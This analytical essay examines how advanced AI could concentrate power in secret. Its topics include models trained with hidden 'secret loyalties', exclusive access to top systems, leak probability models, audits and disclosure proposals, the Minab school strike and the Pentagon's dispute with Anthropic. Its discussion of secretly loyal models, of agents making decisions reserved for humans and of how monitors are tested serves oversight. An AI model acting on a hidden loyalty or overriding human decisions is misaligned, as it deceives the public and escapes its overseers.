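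Because a secret loyalty has to benefit somebody, investigators can list the people, companies and governments with the means to create one and check whether the model favours any of them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also argues that three conditions would have to hold at once for such a loyalty to cause a catastrophe. One is that whoever wants the loyalty can train it into the model. Current experiments suggest this is achievable for narrow behaviours, which are far simpler than planning and carrying out a coup.

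### Exclusive access

An AI system could be honest and still give a few people enormous power if nobody else could use it. Forethought imagines company executives or officials reserving the best AI for themselves, citing security or productivity. They could use millions of copies to plan political campaigns, design weapons, hack military systems and look for loopholes in constitutional law. Their colleagues might use a weaker version without knowing a better one existed.

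Restricting access to an AI is often reasonable. Anthropic, for example, limited access to Mythos Preview because a general release could have helped hackers attack major operating systems and browsers. A restriction is more worrying if the people who impose it also decide who counts as trustworthy, and if no court, legislature or rival institution has access to a similarly capable system.

Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties harder to find, because auditors would be using an older AI to detect a deception designed with a newer one. Sharing the best system with auditors would reduce that disadvantage, but it would mean trusting more people not to steal or misuse it.

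### Three earlier secrets

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. Congress approved the money under vague headings, and only a few of its leaders learned in 1944 what the money was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, dropped an inquiry into one of the project's sites in 1943 at the request of the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. He became vice president in January 1945 and still knew almost nothing about the bomb. Stimson gave him a full briefing on 25 April, almost two weeks after Roosevelt's death made him president.

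For about three years, secrecy hid the atomic bomb project from American voters and legislators far better than from the Soviet Union, the foreign power the United States would soon most want to keep it from. Soviet intelligence had known about Allied work on a bomb since 1941. Its sources later included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed on details of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov became suspicious in 1942 simply because American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

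The Manhattan Project was unusually easy to keep secret because newspapers accepted wartime censorship and most workers did not know what they were making. Security officers still investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk and other leaks, but few listeners could have understood what they heard. The secret ended when the United States bombed Hiroshima, so we do not know how much longer it would have lasted.

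Crypto AG, a Swiss company, is a closer precedent for secret loyalty. It sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They had weaknesses built into many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The machines seemed to work normally, and most of the company's employees did not know who owned it.

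The BND left the arrangement in 1993, and the CIA continued until 2018. Journalists published the full story in 2020, half a century after the purchase. Iran had arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying, and the *Baltimore Sun* had reported in 1995 that the machines were rigged, but the company denied it and kept many of its customers. The Soviet Union and China had never trusted the machines enough to buy them. An institution that buys AI from a supplier it cannot inspect would be in much the same position as Crypto AG's customers, and even a public accusation might not persuade it to stop buying.

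Britain's wartime codebreakers kept quiet for almost as long. Near the end of the Second World War, about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park and its outstations, reading German and other messages. Most of the British public learned about this only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. For nearly 30 years, historians had written about the war without knowing how much of the enemy's plans Allied commanders had read. But the Soviet Union had known during the war, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, gave it decoded messages.

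Thousands of people can evidently keep a secret for decades if they believe it should be kept and fear punishment for revealing it. But the codebreakers were keeping quiet about a victory over Nazi Germany. Staff who thought their employer was taking over their own government would have a much stronger reason to speak.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose that each person who knows a secret has probability p of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. If n people know it, the chance that at least one of them reveals it within t years is

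$$1-(1-p)^{nt}$$

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it comes out within a year is 63% when 1,000 people know it and 2% when 20 do. A company that replaced 980 of its 1,000 researchers with AI, and moved them to other work before they learned anything important, could therefore make a secret about 30 times less likely to come out in the first year.

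The physicist David Robert Grimes used a similar model to assess conspiracy theories in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He estimated p from scandals that had become public, including the US surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed, and concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year, far enough below the 0.1% in the example to change the result greatly.

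| People who know | Exposed within 1 year (p = 0.1%) | Exposed within 10 years (p = 0.1%) | Exposed within 1 year (p = 0.0004%) | Exposed within 10 years (p = 0.0004%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4% | 33% |

At the lower rate, 1,000 people would probably keep a secret for ten years. Grimes's conclusion therefore depends on how much risk of exposure the conspirators will accept.

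His estimates are also biased because they come only from scandals that became public, so they make people look more talkative than they are. Famous successes such as Bletchley Park have the opposite bias, because we remember them for how long they stayed secret. If 9,000 codebreakers had an even chance of keeping quiet for 29 years, the model implies a p of about 2.7 in a million. That is close to Grimes's lowest figure, but people whose country is at war may be much more discreet than employees of a technology company.

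The mathematics has had problems of its own. A commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the parameter values "completely unsupportable", and Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, had to fix several equations, although this did not affect the conclusions for groups of constant size. The version in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, gives the chance of exposure for a constant group of N people as

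$$1-e^{-t\,[1-(1-p)^N]}$$

This formula treats the yearly probability that someone talks as if it were a continuous rate. For 20 people it still gives 2%, but for 1,000 it gives 47% instead of 63%. It can never give more than 63% for the first year, even if a million people know the secret.

These calculations all assume that one leak is enough to expose a secret. The Manhattan Project stayed secret despite many leaks, and Crypto AG's secret held despite a newspaper investigation, because a leak exposes a secret only when people understand and believe it. An engineer who announced that superintelligence had arrived would also have trouble convincing people, since technology companies so often exaggerate what their products can do.

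The assumption that workers decide independently whether to keep a secret also fails for AI workers. A thousand copies of the same model are likely to react to a request for secrecy in similar ways, so either almost all of them would keep the secret or a great many would try to report it. The owner can read everything they write, erase their memories and prevent them from contacting anyone outside. But a thief who copied the model would have the entire workforce. Automation therefore reduces the risk that people will leak a secret, though it may increase the risk of theft.

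### Managers who prefer not to know

People inside an organisation can hide things from one another as well as from the public. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) models a researcher who has a controversial idea and a manager who could approve it. The researcher first needs a pilot study, which could embarrass or disgrace whoever authorised it. If the results are good, the manager can approve the full project, which does political damage of its own. Whoever authorises a step suffers the full damage from it, and the other person suffers only a fraction, x, of that amount.

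The pilot succeeds with probability λ. Write B for the expected benefit of the project if the pilot succeeds, k for the cost of the pilot and c for the cost of the full project. The manager would authorise the pilot openly only if

$$\lambda(B-c)>k$$

The researcher would conduct it in secret if

$$\lambda(B-xc)>k$$

The researcher's condition is easier to meet because the manager will pay most of the cost of the full project. Suppose B is 10, c is 4, k is 2, λ is 0.3 and x is 0.25. An open pilot would give the manager an expected payoff of 0.3 × (10 − 4) − 2 = −0.2, so he would refuse. A secret pilot would give the researcher an expected payoff of 0.3 × (10 − 1) − 2 = 0.7, so she would go ahead. The manager's expected payoff would then be 0.3 × (10 − 4) − 0.5 = 1.3.

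The manager is therefore better off not knowing. If he investigated, he would have to stop the project and get nothing. Joseph and Poznansky show that he may choose not to check on his staff even if checking requires no resources and is perfectly accurate, and he and the researcher have exactly the same preferences. They call this arrangement "don't ask, don't tell".

They illustrate the model with MKULTRA, the CIA's search for methods of mind control. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, authorised the chemist Sidney Gottlieb to run the programme with almost no oversight. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge, while Dulles and other managers did not know the details. The programme became public only in the 1970s. Secrecy also helped produce CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. The Air Force was reluctant to fund a project that many people thought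 would fail, but the CIA could pay for it with less scrutiny.

In Joseph and Poznansky's model, secret research fails more often than open research but occasionally produces a radical success. This helps explain why Congress tolerates it, since legislators want the successes and worry that closer oversight would help foreign spies. The historical cases are few and were chosen to illustrate this mechanism, so they can show that it is plausible but not how often it operates.

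AI could make ignorance more useful to leaders. A minister who asked an AI system to weaken the opposition would not need to know how it planned to do so, and could blame the software if the method came to light. Based on the model, a possible remedy is to increase x by punishing leaders for what happens under their authority even if nobody told them about it. In the example, the researcher would abandon the secret pilot once x rose above about 0.83, because she would have to bear too much of the cost of the full project. Such a rule would also prevent some valuable research from starting.

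### Whether an intelligence explosion could stay secret

Stix and colleagues worry that a company could go through an intelligence explosion internally and accumulate power before anyone outside noticed. The company would have reason to keep it secret, because competitors might speed up if they knew, the government might take over the project or shut it down, and foreign spies would try harder to steal the model. If the company's AI did most of the work, only a small group of people would need to know.

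Speed would also help, because the company would not have to keep the secret for long. If each person who knows the secret has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing it, the chance of exposure over the 17-month acceleration that Chan and colleagues project is about 76% if 1,000 people know and about 3% if 20 do.

The hardware would be much harder to hide. Satellites can photograph data centres under construction, the largest of which need as much electricity as a city. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so investigators can also look for unusually large orders. From these signs, investigators can tell how much computing power a company has but not how the company uses it. A data centre that answers customers' questions looks much like one that runs automated researchers, so a company with a large public business could easily explain why it needs its chips. Most of the construction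 could also be finished before the intelligence explosion began.

Investigators could compare a company's computing power with the amount its customers appear to use. A large gap would suggest heavy internal use, but calculating it would require knowing how efficiently the company runs its models, which the company would probably not disclose. A sudden silence could also be revealing, as it was to Flyorov. Rivals would wonder why a company kept buying chips but stopped releasing better models.

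The need for funding would also make it difficult to hide every advance, because companies raise enormous sums for AI by showing investors growing revenue and better products. They could still finance secret research by selling older models or by showing their best one to a few large investors. A government could pay for the whole project from a classified budget, but more officials would then know about it.

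Rival intelligence services would probably learn the secret fairly early, judging by Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and Bletchley Park. That might prevent a surprise attack on another country without helping citizens at all, since a foreign government could use what it learned in its own planning and say nothing publicly. The voters, judges and legislators who are supposed to control the project would be the most likely to remain ignorant.

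Employees are the people most likely to tell outsiders what an AI can do and whom it obeys. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report safety risks or violations, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, and an employee whose work the government had classified could still face prosecution for going to the press. Legal protection also becomes less useful as fewer employees know these things.

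A completely secret intelligence explosion seems unlikely, because too many investors, suppliers and spies would notice something. A partial secret is much more plausible. The public might know that a company was building powerful AI, while only a few people knew that it was now building it ten times faster.

### Disclosure and outside audits

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards they have and who is responsible for them. It acknowledges that this could encourage competitors to race, but considers the risk minimal compared with the benefits of outside oversight. Delaney and colleagues would require a new risk report whenever a company began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They suggest giving details of security against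 insiders only to regulators, because publishing them could help someone plan a theft.

The government would learn of a hidden capability from confidential reports, but the public might not. If the government itself were misusing the AI, reporting to a single agency would help little. Reporting to several bodies that answer to different people, such as a state regulator and a committee of Congress, would offer more protection, though each additional recipient could leak the reports.

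Pistillo and colleagues want companies to test their oversight by planting flaws in the work of AI agents and counting how many both the monitoring software and the human reviewers miss. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Companies would also list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run, and report any that AI made anyway. They would have to disclose how much computing power AI agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion.

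These measures would reveal a good deal about what AI agents do, but less about whom they serve. Forethought recommends looking for secret loyalties by examining the model, its training data and the code used to train it. It also recommends preventing exclusive access by sharing the most advanced capabilities with several independent groups and keeping security strong enough that even senior executives can't get around it. Without such security, a chief executive might be able to edit the access log.

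Auditors also need the power to require companies to show them evidence. In what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment of a frontier developer to date, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. The auditors had also planned to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but that check was dropped partway through.

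## Whether talk of superintelligence hides who holds power

Talk of superintelligence can obscure who holds power even when nobody keeps a secret. If people expect machines to take over most decisions soon, they may pay less attention to the executives, officials and investors who make those decisions now. Several critics think this is already happening, and some think the people who benefit intend it.

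### The case against inevitability

James O'Sullivan lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork. In an essay for the magazine Noema, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that predictions of inevitable superintelligence benefit the people building it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, for example, warn that it could bring catastrophe while racing to create it. Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. O'Sullivan thinks such a date is convenient for companies because it is close enough to justify huge investments but far enough away to postpone accountability.

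People who accept that superintelligence is coming stop asking whether anyone should build it. Companies can then present themselves as reluctant guardians who need capital, light regulation and control over the important decisions. Amazon already uses handheld devices to direct warehouse workers and monitor their bathroom breaks, and police use facial recognition to identify protesters. Neither practice requires superintelligence, and O'Sullivan thinks a public preoccupied with future machines neglects both.

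| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| The builders of AI are the loudest people predicting superintelligence | Who is speaking |
| Belief in its inevitability attracts investment and weakens demands for regulation | Effect |
| Fear of a future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms | Effect |
| Executives gain authority by posing as guardians | Effect |
| Executives spread the story in order to get these benefits | Motive |

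O'Sullivan's main evidence about motive is what happened after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest funder, offered to hire them. Altman returned and the board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's mission had always been about profit.

The episode shows that Microsoft had great influence over a board it did not formally control, an example of the gap between authority and control that Lasswell described. It is weaker evidence about what anyone believed, because the employees could have thought both that superintelligence was dangerous and that Altman was the best person to manage it.

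The claim that fear of future AI frees companies from regulation also has a problem. O'Sullivan complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strictest obligations on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government. In that case, the fear produced rules for the companies it was supposed to free. O'Sullivan could answer that the order did little for warehouse workers, but he does not measure whether concern about one problem reduces concern about the other, and he acknowledges that the EU's AI Act addresses both.

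He also concedes that abstract work on superintelligence clarified real questions about control and long-term risk. His proposals, such as giving citizens' assemblies authority over police use of facial recognition, do not depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

### Markets, ideology and the state

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, makes a similar case in *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The chapter calls it "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything can justify almost any harm. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres on the grounds that AGI has the best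 chance of solving climate change.

The same reasoning can apply to the state. The chapter cites a 2025 interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein described a general feeling that government would have to be taken apart and rebuilt for the age of AGI. Officials who acted on that feeling could reshape the state before AGI existed.

AI Now's argument is mostly about the effects of such talk. It holds that people who warn of human extinction also help the industry, because they make flawed systems look all-powerful and feed fears of losing a race to China. It compares the present with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, partly out of anxiety about Japan. The programme did not meet its own goals. This is good evidence that fear of a rival can win public money for an AI project that does not work, but it cannot show whether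 today's projects will work.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a stronger claim about motive. They trace the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR. The summary also says that AGI developers centralise power and use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. The paper's abstract, quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, adds that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety.

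The history may explain why some people want AGI, but predictions about AGI can be true even if the idea has a bad origin. The point about testing is more useful. Engineers can test whether a particular model helps with hacking, but no outsider can check a company's promise of "safe AGI" if the company hasn't defined the term.

### Warnings that are useful and true

A warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be correct. Self-interest does make it less informative, for much the same reason that Ceauşescu learned little from cheering crowds. Suppose we give the danger a prior probability p, and a speaker warns of it with probability a if it is real and b if it is not. After hearing the warning, we should raise the probability to

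$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

Suppose we start with a 30% probability that the danger is real. An executive who profits from warnings might give one with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not, so the warning raises our estimate only to 33%. A researcher with nothing to gain might give a warning with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not, which would raise our estimate to 56%. The executive's warning is very weak evidence, but it gives us no reason to think the danger is less likely than we did before.

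Many people who warn of superintelligence do not work for the companies building it. Good and Vinge wrote decades before today's AI companies existed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, which would do little to help the companies sell AI. These examples weaken the claim about motive but do not refute AI Now's claim about effect, since a sincere warning can still attract investors. Not all of these people are fully independent, either. O'Sullivan points out that much of the research on AI risk has been funded by donors who identify with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation.

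AI has also kept improving. AI Now cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Since then, AI has taken over a substantial share of Anthropic's own research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI published similar, though less alarming, evidence in November. The surveyed researchers may still prove right about AGI, but talk of rapid progress is now much harder to dismiss as a sales pitch. O'Sullivan's question about who decides therefore matters more, because the decisions concern a more powerful technology.

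### The dispute over Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law for frontier developers. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, companies would have to assess the risks of their internal models as well as the ones they sell, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The government could block a training run as well as a release. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

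David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. He argued that large companies can absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot. For example, compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but 40% at one with $50 million.

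Sacks added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, but that depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's outline concerns frontier AI, and a law limited to the largest developers, like California's SB 53, would exempt most start-ups. Such a law could still discourage a company that was about to catch up with the leaders.

Other parts of the plan look like a poor way to protect Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. An industry trying to escape control would normally ask for the opposite. But a market leader might accept these burdens if they hurt its rivals more.

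The political scientist Dave Karpf had already responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject, from September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He believed that Amodei's concern was genuine, but noted that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf was especially doubtful about outside evaluators. He argued that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them, whereas evaluators who worked beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for jobs there. The November plan meets the first objection by asking for a legal requirement, but evaluators would still be tempted by the better salary.

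Critics more afraid of superintelligence than Amodei think he asks for too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted almost uselessly short. A sincere company might choose a short wait to avoid losing ground to rivals that did not wait at all, but so might a cynical company that wanted to look good with little sacrifice.

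O'Sullivan and Sacks both distrust AI executives, but O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence helps companies avoid regulation, while Sacks thinks Amodei uses it to get regulation that suits him. If supporting either weak or strict rules proves bad faith, no proposal could show good faith. It is more useful to ask who would gain the power to stop AI companies. Amodei proposes giving a government agency the power to stop his own company's training runs. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a proposal the same day calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become, but Parekh notes that they did not name anyone to enforce those limits.

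Any executives who hoped their warnings would win political deference had little to show for it by late 2026. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with them. VandeHei and Allen note that Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. That failure also fits O'Sullivan's account, because companies that talk about regulation without getting any remain free to do as they like.

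### A machine in the chain of decision

Responsibility can become unclear even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose an analyst enters a building in a database as a military site, and nobody updates the entry after the building's use changes. Software combines that entry with other data and recommends the building as a target. An officer checks the recommendation, a commander approves it and a crew fires the missile. Afterwards the analyst can say the entry was correct when it was made, the software company can say its program worked as designed, and the officer can say the system recommended the target.

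Human approval may add little if people have no time to disagree. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets in a day and ten are mistakes. A team spending half an hour on each target would need about 21 people working around the clock and might find most of the mistakes. One person spending 20 seconds on each could finish in less than six hours but would probably miss nearly all the mistakes. In both cases, an official could truthfully say that a human had approved every strike.

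The same thing can happen in civilian life. A warehouse worker deals with a device that sets the pace of work, but a manager chose that pace. Gebru told TIME that many people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and called this part of a concerted effort to hide what is going on. "Concerted" implies intent, but responsibility would become just as unclear if no one had planned it.

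### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the US airstrike was a war crime, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports. In September the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility (The Yeshiva World, *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026).

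The explanation of the strike comes from press reports. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. It also reported that Maven, a targeting system made by the company Palantir, had recommended the school site. Erfan adds that the military relied on AI targeting for work that used to take human analysts hours.

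According to EconoTimes, retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision.

Petraeus and Bloomberg's sources could both be right. Maven could have worked as Palantir designed it and recommended a school as a target because its data were old. A human could then have relied too heavily on the recommendation and approved the strike. Much of the responsibility would lie with the people who decided to trust the system and to cut the staff who might have caught the error.

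Headlines can add to the confusion. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but the Pentagon has published no such conclusion, and most of the failures described in the article are human. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the military began an investigation in March and interviewed service members. It also cites a CNN report that a separate intelligence review was delayed. According to EconoTimes, the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 23 October, which left AI's role unresolved.

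US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence. This software could catch an outdated entry that a tired analyst would miss. But if it made the same mistake as the first system, officers could blame it too.

### Records that would reveal disguise

The Pentagon's silence is weak evidence of disguise, because armies keep many investigations secret whether or not they have something to hide. If officials released only the records that cleared them, that would be stronger evidence.

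The most useful records of the Minab strike would be audit logs showing what Maven recommended, how old its data were, who approved the strike and how long that person spent reviewing it. Logs from other strikes would show how often officers rejected a recommendation. If they almost never rejected one, either the software was extraordinarily accurate or the human check was largely a formality. Contracts could show whether Palantir or the military had to keep the data current. Rules published before the war could show which official was responsible for checking that a target was not a school.

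Ownership records would show who gains when investors believe in superintelligence, but not whether executives' claims about it are sincere. Investigators could check that by comparing executives' public statements with their internal forecasts. A company that told Congress superintelligence was two years away while privately planning for twenty would be misleading people. If its private forecasts were as uncertain as its public ones, and it revised both when the evidence changed, it would more likely be honestly uncertain. Lobbying records could similarly test Amodei's plan by showing whether Anthropic supports the clauses that would bind it when Congress starts to write them.

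## How AI developers are drawn into the security state

Amodei's plan would have Congress give the government formal power over AI developers. In 2026 the US government used a good deal of such power without any new law. AI companies had been moving closer to the military and the intelligence agencies for several years, and a company can become closely tied to the state without being nationalised. A developer keeps its shareholders and chief executive, but comes to rely so heavily on government customers, permissions and secrets that it can hardly refuse a request. Agencies also come to rely on the developer, which gives it some power to refuse.

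### Six channels

The most ordinary way AI developers are drawn into the security state is through contracts. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024 (Judge Rita Lin, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Losing that money would not hurt a large developer much. But the government can tell its contractors to stop dealing with a company, and Anthropic estimated that this would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone. That is at least 20 times what the contract could pay in an average year.

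Agencies also want early access to models. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, the government could use the weeks before its release to repair its own systems and to break into other people's. It matters which agency gets the model, because a spy agency would have more use for the flaws it found than a civilian one would. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

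The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. Once a developer takes on such work, employees with clearances can know things about it that their colleagues, and perhaps their directors, are not allowed to know. A developer that has built a business on secret work can also lose that business if the government withdraws its clearance.

US export controls also restrict what a company may share at home. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Many AI researchers in America are foreign citizens, so an export rule can determine who may work on a model as well as who may buy it.

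In an emergency a government can compel a company to help. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950, lets the president make companies fill defence orders before others. It plainly covers a mill that already makes steel plate, but it is less clear whether it could force a software company to make a version of its product that it has never sold. In 1952 President Truman went further and seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

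The last channel is the movement of staff between government and AI developers. Paul Nakasone ran the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, until February 2024, and joined OpenAI's board four months later. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Officials have a reason to treat a developer gently if they hope to work for it, and executives who hold commissions have a reason not to embarrass the army. But governments also badly need people who understand AI, so appointments alone cannot show which side is influencing the other.

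### Three earlier arrangements

During the Second World War, American censors read international telegrams. In August 1945 army codebreakers asked the three main companies that carried them, RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International, to keep handing over copies in peacetime. The companies' lawyers thought this was illegal, but the executives agreed, and in 1947 the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, assured them that the government would protect them from prosecution. No court ever approved the arrangement, which later became known as Project SHAMROCK and passed to the NSA. In its final years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month.

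The government ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, while a Senate committee under Frank Church was investigating the intelligence agencies. The committee published its findings that November over the Ford administration's objections. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which generally required agencies to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes.

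PRISM, which began in 2007, relied on legal orders rather than voluntary help. The government required internet companies, including Microsoft, Google and Facebook, to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including any they had received from Americans. Yahoo challenged its order in the surveillance court and lost. The government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day, and the company could not tell its users about the case. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM in June 2013. Companies responded by encrypting more of their traffic and publishing figures on government requests, but PRISM continued, and Congress renewed the law behind it in 2018 and 2024.

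The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians, ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produced it. Many scientists had lobbied against an earlier bill that would have given the armed forces a larger role. The Act also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, whether or not that person worked for the government. Contractors still did much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran Los Alamos.

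Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 by letting companies build and operate nuclear power plants under licence. It abolished the commission twenty years later, largely because the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Civilian control of the weapons also weakened during the 1950s, as presidents transferred custody of most of them to the armed forces. The secrecy rules remained in force, and in 1979 the government used them to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It gave up six months later, after others published similar information.

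SHAMROCK stayed secret for 30 years and PRISM for about six. Exposure ended SHAMROCK because it had no legal basis, whereas PRISM had one and Congress chose to keep it. The atomic monopoly was never secret in the same way, because voters knew that it existed and who ran it, although they knew little about what it did. A legal basis can therefore make an arrangement easier to contest but also harder to end.

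### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's rules for military customers allowed them to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to remove most of them but kept those two bans.

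Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI can do, so a promise to obey the law would protect people less than it seemed to. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense), did not want any supplier to have a veto over military operations. He told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them.

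At the same meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Either step would have taken the decision away from the company. Lin later saw a contradiction in treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. The two threats are easier to reconcile if officials valued the model but distrusted its makers.

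Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk followed in letters dated 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 4 March Emil Michael, the official whose four-page memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a contract.

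Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her later that month. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI while the United States was at war with Iran.

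On 7 April Anthropic announced its plans for Mythos, its newest model, which has advanced hacking abilities. Officials who were supposed to be cutting ties with the company now wanted the model. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. Lin cites news reports from about the same time that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos.

### An order, a ban and an unpublished framework

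By May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump had planned to sign an executive order that month in front of technology executives. Lawfare, a website on national security law, recounts that phone calls from David Sacks and other industry leaders reportedly stopped the ceremony hours before it was due to start. One fear was that voluntary review would turn into licensing. On 2 June Trump signed a revised order that cut the government's period of access before a model's release from 90 days to 30.

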